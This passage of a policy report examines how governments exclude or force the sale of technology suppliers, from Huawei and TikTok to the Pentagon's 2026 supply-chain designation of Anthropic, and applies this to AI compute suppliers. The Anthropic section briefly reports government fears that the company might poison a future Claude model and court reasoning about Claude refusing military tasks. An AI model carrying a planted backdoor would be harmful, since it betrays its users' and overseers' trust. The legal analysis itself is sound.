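In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker, supply up to 35% of the outer parts of its 5G networks. It reversed the decision that July, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on and British security officials could no longer vouch for its equipment. Parliament then passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. In October 2022 a minister designated Huawei under the Act and sent legally binding directions to 35 network operators, which can be fined up to 10% of their turnover if they do not comply.

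The operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, a deadline that BT missed. They have until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks altogether. The government estimated that the policy would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two or three years. The operators and their customers bear that cost.

The United States chose to pay smaller carriers for the same work. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for the rip-and-replace programme, but approved claims came to $4.98 billion, so the telecoms regulator could cover only about 40% of them. Many carriers said they could not finish the work with that amount. Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it had told carriers to remove the equipment. The regulator scheduled a spectrum auction for June 2026 to help repay that money.

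Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, was much easier to exclude. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from companies tied to countries it regards as foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia. It sent Kaspersky a preliminary finding, considered the company's reply and rejected the safeguards it offered. The final order of June 2024 banned new American sales after a month and updates from the end of September. Existing customers could legally keep the program, but it soon became useless without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business and passed its customers to another company, whose antivirus software appeared on many of their computers without their asking.

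Kaspersky had offered outside checks on its software, but Commerce objected that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, any of which could carry something harmful. A cloud provider that services its own machines has comparable access. The Commerce rules, however, apply only to companies with foreign-adversary ties, so they could cover a Chinese-controlled data-centre operator but not Amazon or Nvidia. The government has hesitated even against Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the government had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres before a summit with China.

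The EU has so far relied on advice. In 2020 it recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers in 5G, and fewer than half did so in the first few years. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding system as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, then list suppliers that those countries or their companies control. Mobile operators would have three years to remove listed suppliers from the key parts of their networks. Telecoms companies object that this would cost them billions of euros. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

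Officials can apply the proposal quickly because they only have to prove where a supplier's controllers are, not anything about its conduct. That test works for Huawei, but it would help much less with an American cloud provider that had poor security or a Singapore company whose real owner was unknown.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used exclusion powers against Anthropic in 2026. The company had worked with the military since 2024 and held a top-secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

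In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

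The department relied on two statutes that define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Both require the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

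**The order to contractors.** Hegseth's post went further than either statute. It said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, SpaceX launches its satellites and Broadcom sells it software. Read literally, the order would have made each of these companies choose between the military and Anthropic.

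Those five companies account for about $550 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus, some of which it signed after February. Anthropic could not have trained or sold its models at anything like the same scale without them. The order would arguably have covered Amazon's and Google's investments as well as their sales. It's hard to know what the suppliers would have done. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is capped at $9 billion across four companies, which is less than Amazon now expects from Anthropic in a single year. But Amazon also has other government work to lose.

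The government later conceded in court that this part of the post had no statutory basis, but refused to agree to an injunction against it. Before the court blocked the order, law firms had told clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about the order. So an order with no legal basis can do damage as long as companies fear that the Pentagon will quietly stop hiring them.

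Congress could pass a law similar to Hegseth's order. Since August 2020, a federal law has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use Huawei equipment as an important part of their systems, even for unrelated work. But that ban covers only the use of particular products, so it doesn't stop a contractor from selling to Huawei.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days from the notice to file such a challenge (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

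The government argued to the judge that it could no longer trust Anthropic because of the company's hostility in the press and its questions about one military operation. It feared that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. It also argued that ending only its own contract would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products.

Lin found that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter a model once the military had installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a hearing. In its four-page justification, the department said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile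 manner through the press".

The procedure was also poor. The regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He did so one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The notices to Congress discussed no alternatives. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

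Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that the courts should review national security decisions, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do, but it does not by itself explain why the military's other suppliers should stop trading with the company.

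In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the word "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and could therefore deny the military a function it wanted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered the point about installed models by saying that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

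The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude. It thought the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because the department sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, received a reply and refused on 3 June to reconsider. It also rejected the free-speech claim, noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department was giving it contracts, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

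Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions. She warned that under a broader reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts mostly applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, though they disagree about motive. The timeline supports the D.C. Circuit's account of why the contract talks failed. But Michael's own memorandum lists the company's press statements among the reasons for the designation, so it is hard to accept that speech played no part.

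| Court | What it is deciding | Latest ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court in San Francisco | The 2010 law, the contractor order and the president's order | For Anthropic, 27 August | Permanent injunction in force |
| Ninth Circuit | Government's appeal against the March injunction | None | On hold at both sides' request, pending the D.C. Circuit case |
| D.C. Circuit | The 2018 Act | For the government, 25 September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

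Anthropic argued in its petition of 13 October that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition a week later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

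For now, contractors may not use Claude to perform covered federal contracts, though they may use it for other customers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting or personnel software, and predicts that some firms will drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Amazon and Google may sell Anthropic as much computing power as they like.

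National Law Review argues that, on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The same would be true of nearly every firm that supplies AI developers directly. Amazon can suspend an account, and Nvidia can change how its chips behave through firmware updates. If Congress copied the 2018 definition into a law on AI suppliers, almost every supplier would meet it. The only real limit would be the duty to consider less intrusive measures, and the D.C. Circuit required little of the Pentagon on that point.

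A better law would use the narrower definition from 2010, or at least require officials to explain in writing which alternatives they rejected and why. It should also bar officials from writing the risk assessment of a supplier they are negotiating with, a rule that would have disqualified Michael.

### An order against a small operator

Suppose a company runs one data centre with 4,000 Blackwell chips and rents them all to a frontier developer that uses 200,000 chips in total. Investigators find that the majority shareholder holds the shares for a foreign state-owned company, and that staff can copy the developer's model weights.

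The trigger is clearly met under any of the definitions if the evidence is sound. Some of the evidence will be secret, but the share register and the inspection results need not be, so the operator can answer the most important allegations. The regulator could order the developer to remove its weights at once, because a thief could steal them in minutes, and give the operator 30 days to respond before making the exclusion permanent. If the operator proved that the shareholder was independent, the temporary order would lapse.

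The developer would lose 2% of its chips and could probably rent replacements within weeks. If it paid for both sets for three months, the overlap would cost about $26 million at $3 per chip per hour. A frontier developer can afford that without public money. The order should name the operator's affiliates and successors, because otherwise the same owners could avoid it by opening another company.

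A government can credibly threaten to exclude a small operator, and this is dangerous because the operator may have no other customer and lacks the lawyers and political connections of a large cloud provider. If the intelligence is wrong, a good company will probably fail before a court hears the case. Advance notice therefore matters most for the firms that governments can most easily do without.

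### An order against Nvidia or TSMC

Suppose a hostile government has tampered with Nvidia's firmware updates, and the regulator orders developers to stop buying and using Nvidia chips. The evidence might be better than in the first case and the danger far greater.

If Nvidia made 60% of the AI computing power in use, its competitors would have to expand from 40% to 100% of today's total to replace it. Even if their installed chips doubled every year, that would take about 16 months, and total computing power would then be no higher than at the start. The competitors would need TSMC to make the extra chips, and developers would have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's systems. In the meantime, the order excluding Nvidia would cut developers off from the only company able to repair the firmware on its chips.

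An order against TSMC would be worse, because TSMC makes the chips that would replace Nvidia's. Samsung has a small fraction of TSMC's business, and a chip designer has to rework a design before another foundry can make it, which usually takes more than a year. The US government has already had a reason to act against TSMC, which made components for Huawei's front company. Reuters reported in April 2025 that BIS was considering a fine of $1 billion or more, but nobody seems to have seriously proposed cutting TSMC off.

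If the regulator excluded a supplier like Nvidia or TSMC, it would have to give every developer a waiver the same day. The supplier would know this beforehand, so the threat of exclusion wouldn't make it more careful. The American ban on ZTE lasted three months, even though ZTE was far easier to replace than either company.

Waivers also weaken the government's case in court. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the six-month phase-out, and in spring 2026 the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Judge Lin took the continuing cooperation as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. That inference can be wrong, since a government can depend on a supplier it has good reason to fear. But a regulator that called Nvidia an unacceptable risk and then let everyone keep its chips would face the same argument, and the evidence against the regulator would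 be stronger.

A company with few substitutes is nearly safe from exclusion however badly it behaves, while a small company is at risk even when it behaves well. A company's size should not decide whether it is excluded, but preventing that would take more suppliers, because I can't see how any wording of the law would do it.

### Conditions, monitoring and phased removal

A regulator that cannot exclude a supplier can still restrict it. Britain's first policy on Huawei, for example, kept the company out of the core of the network and away from sensitive sites, and limited its share elsewhere. An AI regulator could likewise let a cloud provider it has doubts about run a developer's ordinary computing but forbid it to hold the weights of the newest models. A cap on market share would do little about TSMC, because developers have nowhere else to send the rest of their orders.

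Monitoring has a mixed record. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its equipment under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risk. The inspectors found problems but had little power to make Huawei fix them. BIS had more leverage over ZTE, which was under a suspended ban and had to accept a BIS-appointed compliance team for ten years. The threat of a ban was credible, though, because ZTE could be replaced.

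Monitoring might work somewhat better for Nvidia's firmware. An independent laboratory could examine each update before developers install it, much as the Pentagon tested each version of Claude. Kaspersky's updates came too often to be tested this way, but chip firmware changes far less frequently. Developers could also keep the previous version ready in case something went wrong. Testing would not catch everything, and it would delay urgent repairs.

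Phased removal is the most practical remedy where some substitutes exist. The regulator first bans new purchases, then has the supplier's products removed from the most sensitive sites, and leaves the rest until they wear out. AI chips usually stay in service for around five years, so a ban on new purchases would eventually remove most of a supplier's chips without anyone having to scrap them early. Britain's timetable for Huawei was about as long. The American programme suggests that a state that intends to pay for any of this should find the money first.

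These remedies take years, but a supplier whose staff are copying model weights needs to be stopped within days. The regulator could have an emergency power for such cases, limited to the sites and people involved, that expires after 30 days unless a judge who has seen the secret evidence extends it. If the problem is the operator's owner and not its staff or machines, a forced sale would remove the danger and keep the data centre running.

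## Forcing a sale: when a regulator can order divestiture

A divestiture order requires a company to sell a business or a shareholding. Governments use these orders mostly against foreign buyers. They are much harder to use against an American supplier that owns part of an American developer, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

### The steps of an order

In April 2024 HieFo, a new Delaware company, paid about $2.9 million for the chip business of EMCORE, a New Jersey corporation. The business makes indium phosphide chips, which are used in the lasers that send data through optical fibre. On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell it. The order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, contains almost every step needed to force a sale.

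The government first has to show that the law covers the owner and the deal. Trump's order that HieFo divest EMCORE's chip and wafer business relied on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president block or undo foreign purchases of American businesses. HieFo was an American company, but it counted as a foreign person under the Act because a Chinese citizen controlled it (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer*, 2026).

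The president also needed credible evidence that HieFo "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, and had to judge other laws inadequate to deal with the threat. He did not have to show that HieFo had done anything wrong. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement On The President's Decision Ordering The Divestment Of Interests* names two risks: that someone could get hold of EMCORE's know-how, and that HieFo could divert the chips away from American customers.

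The order gave HieFo 180 days, until 1 July 2026, to sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews such purchases, could extend the deadline. Until the committee confirmed the sale, HieFo had to report progress every week and could not let outsiders into the business or move its assets in ways that would obstruct the sale. In larger cases, the owner often has to hand control to an independent trustee, who sells the business if the owner misses the deadline.

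The committee also had 30 days to object to any buyer HieFo proposed. It could consider the buyer's nationality and any family, financial or employment ties to HieFo, because a sale to a close associate would change little. The ban on owning the assets did not cover HieFo's American directors, so one of them could perhaps have taken over the business.

To enforce the divestiture, officials could enter HieFo's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order audits at its expense. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

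### Foreign-investment review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. If the business works in sensitive technologies, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that give the investor a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. Companies often settle with the committee privately, so a forced sale may leave almost no public record.

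One such sale involved Rain AI, a California start-up that designs AI chips and whose early investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI. Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, helped lead a $25 million investment round in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to sell its stake, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), and the fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor. The government published no finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fund was a real danger or whether weaker conditions would have been enough.

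Presidents seldom order a sale themselves. The order against HieFo was the second such order in a year, compared with two prohibitions in all of Biden's term, according to Paul, Weiss' *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From U.S. Technology Company*. HieFo did not tell CFIUS about its purchase until the committee's staff started asking, and the order came 20 months after the deal closed.

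Courts cannot review a president's finding under section 721, but they can review the procedure behind it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives a minister similar powers and, unlike the American law, also covers British buyers. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese parent, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, from 14% to 100%. The UK Government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) required Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. The minister thought that Nexperia might restart work there on compound semiconductors (chips made from materials other than plain silicon) and so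 undermine British capabilities. He also feared that the site could give Nexperia access to nearby chip firms' expertise. According to Evertiq, Nexperia had offered not to work on compound semiconductors and to give the government a direct role in managing the factory.

The sale took almost 16 months. The American company Vishay agreed to buy the factory for $177 million and completed the purchase in March 2024, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia's Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024). The minister also attached conditions to Vishay's purchase, in a second order announced in the UK Government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024).

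### A law aimed at one company

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the assets behind its American service. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration spent two years negotiating safeguards with it but decided that it could neither monitor the company nor trust it to comply. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok and gave them 270 days to complete a "qualified divestiture", with one possible extension of up to 90 days. Without such a sale by the deadline, app stores and hosting companies could not serve TikTok in the United States. A sale qualified only if the president determined that it would end Chinese control and rule out any cooperation on TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

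The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found that the government's main reason for the law, stopping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. They therefore applied a moderately demanding test, which required the law to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The law passed because TikTok could stay open if ByteDance sold it. The government did not have to prove that China had already taken the data, because the justices deferred to Congress's prediction that it might.

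The court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its ruling, which depended on TikTok's size, the data it collected and control by a foreign adversary. A forced sale of Amazon's shares in Anthropic would not involve control by a foreign adversary. But it would restrict less speech, and the justices noted that nobody had found a case in which they treated a rule on corporate control as a direct restriction of expression.

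TikTok shut down briefly at the deadline and soon returned (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump promised not to enforce the law and kept postponing enforcement for a year. The law allowed fines of $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion across TikTok's American audience, so Oracle and the other companies that served TikTok in the meantime relied heavily on his promise.

The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, which supplied compute to OpenAI, took 15% of a new American company, as did the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law presumes foreign-adversary control, and licensed its algorithm to the new company. Critics doubted that this arrangement complied with the ban on cooperation, but the law left that judgement to the president.

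### Competition law

Under American competition law, a court can break up a domestic firm, but only after the government has proved at trial that the firm broke the law. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit overturned an order to split Microsoft in two and said a judge should look for a clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the firm's market power before ordering a breakup.

Google has benefited from this test. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. By then the case had taken almost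 five years, and both sides appealed in early 2026.

In a second case, over advertising technology, the Justice Department asked for the sale of Google's ad exchange. At closing arguments in November 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema worried about delay, because a sale order would be hard to enforce while Google appealed.

The Google search case could have forced a supplier to sell its stake in a frontier developer. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google give up its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

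The government has an easier standard to meet when it challenges a purchase of shares, because the Clayton Act of 1914 requires it to show only that the effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. The best precedent is the case against du Pont, a chemical company that supplied General Motors with paint and fabrics and owned 23% of its shares. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that du Pont had broken the Act, although it had bought the shares almost 40 years earlier. In 1961 the court ordered du Pont to give up the whole stake, calling divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure".

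Du Pont provided about two-thirds of the paint General Motors bought. Amazon accounts for only about 12% of Anthropic's spending commitments, and Anthropic rents from many other providers, so the government would have a harder case against Amazon. Nvidia's position at OpenAI is closer to du Pont's, since the buildings whose leases Nvidia guarantees will contain almost only Nvidia systems. But OpenAI has also ordered chips from AMD, an Nvidia competitor.

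### MGM's half of the Borgata

A licensing regulator can bring about a sale without the power to order one. In 2009 New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement objected to MGM's partner in a Macau casino, Pansy Ho, because it thought she depended on her father, Stanley Ho, whom it linked to organised crime. He denied any such links, and Nevada's regulators had already accepted the partnership. New Jersey had no authority over a casino in Macau, but MGM needed a New Jersey licence to own half of the Borgata in Atlantic City, so it had to choose between the two casinos.

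MGM chose to keep its Macau business. Under a settlement in March 2010, it put its half of the Borgata into a trust and agreed to sell it. MGM kept its right to the proceeds but gave up any part in running the casino. It could direct the sale for the first 18 months, and after that the trustee had another year to sell without consulting MGM.

The trust never sold the stake. Regulators extended the deadline several times, and in 2011 MGM gained a majority of the Macau company, which weakened the argument that the Ho family could influence it. In 2013 MGM applied to return, and in September 2014 New Jersey's Casino Control Commission found it suitable and let it take back its half. The trust had addressed the regulator's concern for four years with little harm to the Borgata's customers, and the regulator could reverse it when the facts changed. A reversible remedy is useful when the evidence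 about an owner is incomplete, as it often is in national security cases.

### Which routes reach Amazon, Google and Nvidia

The table applies each route to the stakes that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic and that Nvidia holds in OpenAI.

| Route | What the government must show | Does it reach these stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign-investment review | A foreign investor and a security risk | No |
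| British investment review | Control of, or material influence over, a firm with business in Britain, and a security risk | Only if a supplier gains real influence |
| The TikTok law | An app controlled by a foreign adversary | No |
| Competition law | Harm to competition, proved in court | Yes, probably after years |
| Licence conditions | An owner or partner the regulator finds unsuitable | Not until someone creates the licence |

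CFIUS has no power over American investors, however much influence they have. It could examine TSMC, which bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, but a small stake that came with no board seat or technical information would probably fall outside its jurisdiction. MGX is a more likely subject because it has invested in both OpenAI and Stargate, the data-centre venture that serves OpenAI.

British law applies to investors of any nationality, but it requires voting power or material influence. In November 2024 Britain's competition authority, which uses a similar test in merger cases, decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. The minister could reach a different view if the suppliers converted their notes or gained votes, but it would be extraordinary for Britain to order one American company to sell its shares in another.

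If Amazon needed a licence to sell compute to frontier developers, a regulator could make it choose between the licence and its Anthropic shares, as New Jersey did with MGM. The threat of losing the licence would be credible only if the loss were limited, for example to hosting new models. The regulator could instead put the condition in the developer's licence. Casino companies commonly write into their charters a right to buy back shares from any holder that regulators find unsuitable, and a law could require the same of Anthropic and OpenAI.

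### A statute that would reach them

An agency would need Congress to give it the power to order a divestiture. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would require new legislation before agencies could set up an approval system for AI models, because judges expect clear authority for decisions of great economic importance. Courts would require the same authority for an order to sell shares worth over $100 billion.

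Congress has passed such a law before, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. It generally required groups that had bought up electricity and gas companies across the country to shrink to a single connected system, whether or not they were foreign or had broken competition law. The Securities and Exchange Commission decided what each group had to sell. Groups had a year to comply, or two if they needed it, and the Commission could ask a court to enforce its orders. The Supreme Court upheld the central provision in 1946, and the Commission eventually broke up most of the large groups.

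A similar law for AI could cover any company that sells a frontier developer a substantial amount of compute and holds an economic interest of more than, say, 5% in that developer. It should count non-voting shares and rights to acquire shares, such as Amazon's convertible notes. Representative Jayapal's charter framework would ban cross-shareholdings outright. Requiring a finding of improper influence before a forced sale would be better, because these stakes do not all carry the same influence. The regulator would have to identify the right or conduct that gave the supplier that influence and explain why a lesser measure would fail. Before ordering a sale, it could, for instance, make Amazon give up any right to be consulted on Anthropic's decisions.

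While a sale was pending, the supplier would not be able to vote its shares, convert notes or receive confidential information as an investor. If the supplier missed the deadline, a trustee would take over the sale. The regulator would also need to approve large buyers, and it should not approve other suppliers. Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom already have stakes in Anthropic, so without this rule Amazon's shares could go to one of them.

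Suppliers' shares in Anthropic generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so forcing Amazon and Google to sell would create a large new block of votes. The founders could then lose their 50.1% majority, unless the company's charter protects it. A regulator that wanted Anthropic's management to be independent might therefore prefer that Amazon and Google keep their nonvoting shares.

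Selling the shares would also leave Amazon with Anthropic's cloud order and with access to the servers, so it would do little to prevent model theft or a supply interruption.

### Compensation and punishment

Amazon could object that a forced sale takes its property without compensation. TikTok made this argument, but the D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected it, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case. A regulation automatically counts as a taking if it leaves the owner with no economic use of the property, and ByteDance could still sell TikTok or spin it off. The company replied that Chinese export rules made a sale impossible, but the court said China had caused that problem. Amazon could still seek compensation for a partial loss, which courts decide by weighing the size of the loss and what the investor could reasonably have expected. Its claim would be weak, though, because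 it would keep the sale price. Even if its stake sold for only $50 billion, less than half its value at the offer price, Amazon would receive almost three times the roughly $18 billion it has invested.

The question is still open in Britain. In December 2022 a minister ordered LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, to sell Upp, a broadband start-up in the east of England. LetterOne had bought the company before the 2021 Act took effect, and an official had told it beforehand that she "could not imagine" the government stepping in. The Act lets ministers give financial help after an order, but the minister refused LetterOne's request.

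The Court of Appeal held in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) that human rights law did not entitle LetterOne to full market value for Upp. LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market, chosen the buyer and kept the money, and Parliament had passed the Act without a compensation scheme. LetterOne appealed to the UK Supreme Court, whose case page for *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026) lists the issue as whether the state can leave an owner with less than market value when paying the full amount would not undermine the policy. The court heard the appeal on 10 November 2026 and had not ruled by late that month.

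A law that names Amazon would also invite the objection that Congress was punishing a company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected that objection to the TikTok law after considering whether the law resembled historical punishments, whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had clearly meant to punish. The court compared the law to earlier ones that kept companies out of particular lines of business, and noted that ByteDance could escape the ban at any time by selling TikTok. It also held that naming one firm did not deny that firm equal treatment, because the government had identified risks specific to TikTok.

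Amazon could argue that its case differs from ByteDance's because no foreign government controls Amazon. Congress could avoid much of the argument by setting general criteria, which would now cover perhaps half a dozen suppliers. Motive would also matter. Judge Lin found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and a divestiture order that followed a quarrel between a president and a company would also be suspected of being retaliation. That is a reason to give the decision to an independent commission, subject to court review.

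### Fire-sale prices and lost funding

Buyers who know that an owner has to sell can offer less. LetterOne had put £143.7 million into Upp, and according to its evidence, only one viable offer remained by August 2023, from Virgin Media O2. Bidders had a reason to wait, because if LetterOne stopped funding Upp, they could buy the assets more cheaply from an administrator. Upp sold for much less than LetterOne had invested, but the investment included money for growth that had not yet happened, so the gap does not measure the effect of the order.

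Silicon UK's *Newport Wafer Fab Sold To US Buyer For $177m* reports that Nexperia paid $87 million for the Newport factory, which sold for about twice that. Nexperia had also spent heavily on equipment and staff before the sale, so it may not have made a profit. Nexperia (2023) still called the order "wrongful" when it announced the sale.

The Borgata shows how much an owner can gain by waiting. In 2010 a bidder offered about $250 million for MGM's half, but the sale fell through. Six years later MGM paid its partner roughly $600 million, after debt, for the other half. The market had improved a good deal by then, but an owner with a strict deadline would have had to take the 2010 offer.

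Listed shares are much easier to sell than a broadband start-up, but Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic, whose entire share offering raised $107.3 billion. If both had to sell within HieFo's 180 days, they would have to sell about $1.6 billion of shares every trading day. Over five years, they would have to sell about $160 million a day, which the market could probably absorb easily. Amazon could also distribute its Anthropic shares to its own shareholders, which would require no buyers. Du Pont disposed of most of its General Motors stock that way between 1962 and 1965, after Congress changed the tax rules to make it affordable.

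The strongest objection is that developers need the suppliers' money. Amazon and Google have offered Anthropic up to $35 billion more, and a forced sale would probably end those offers. Anthropic could manage without them, since it had ample cash even before it went public. OpenAI would suffer more because it has no listed shares to sell. An order covering Nvidia's guarantees as well as its shares could leave OpenAI without the leases on its Ohio buildings, so the regulator should let existing guarantees stay in place until they expire.

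New developers would suffer most. In 2023, when Anthropic was small, Amazon and Google were among the few investors willing to commit billions of dollars to it. A law could let suppliers finance a young developer but require them to sell their shares within, say, five years of the developer going public. Amazon would probably have invested in Anthropic even under that rule, because it would have kept both the cloud contract and the profit on its shares.

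## Cost, staffing, foreign suppliers and political discretion

A licensing regime for suppliers would need investigators, engineers and accountants. In the United States, BIS is the obvious agency to employ them, because it already licenses chip exports and runs the office that banned Kaspersky.

### What BIS can handle now

In fiscal year 2024 BIS had funding for 585 positions, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. Licensing had 218 of them, about the same as in 2013, although the number of applications BIS processed had risen by 53% to 37,943 in 2023. Enforcement had 247. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and it could not show GAO how it arrived at the staffing numbers it requests from Congress each year.

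The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average in 2023 was 38 days. BIS points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed it down and that the law allows 90 days.

Companies describe much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that 56% of respondents reported an average wait above 180 days and a third reported one above 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and companies with a grievance are more likely to reply. But both accounts can be true, because BIS's average covers only finished applications. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) found that some applications had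 been waiting one to two years.

In a July 2026 letter, Senator Warren cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, holds up applications while he reviews them himself (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS says it has stopped rubber-stamping applications. By its count, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

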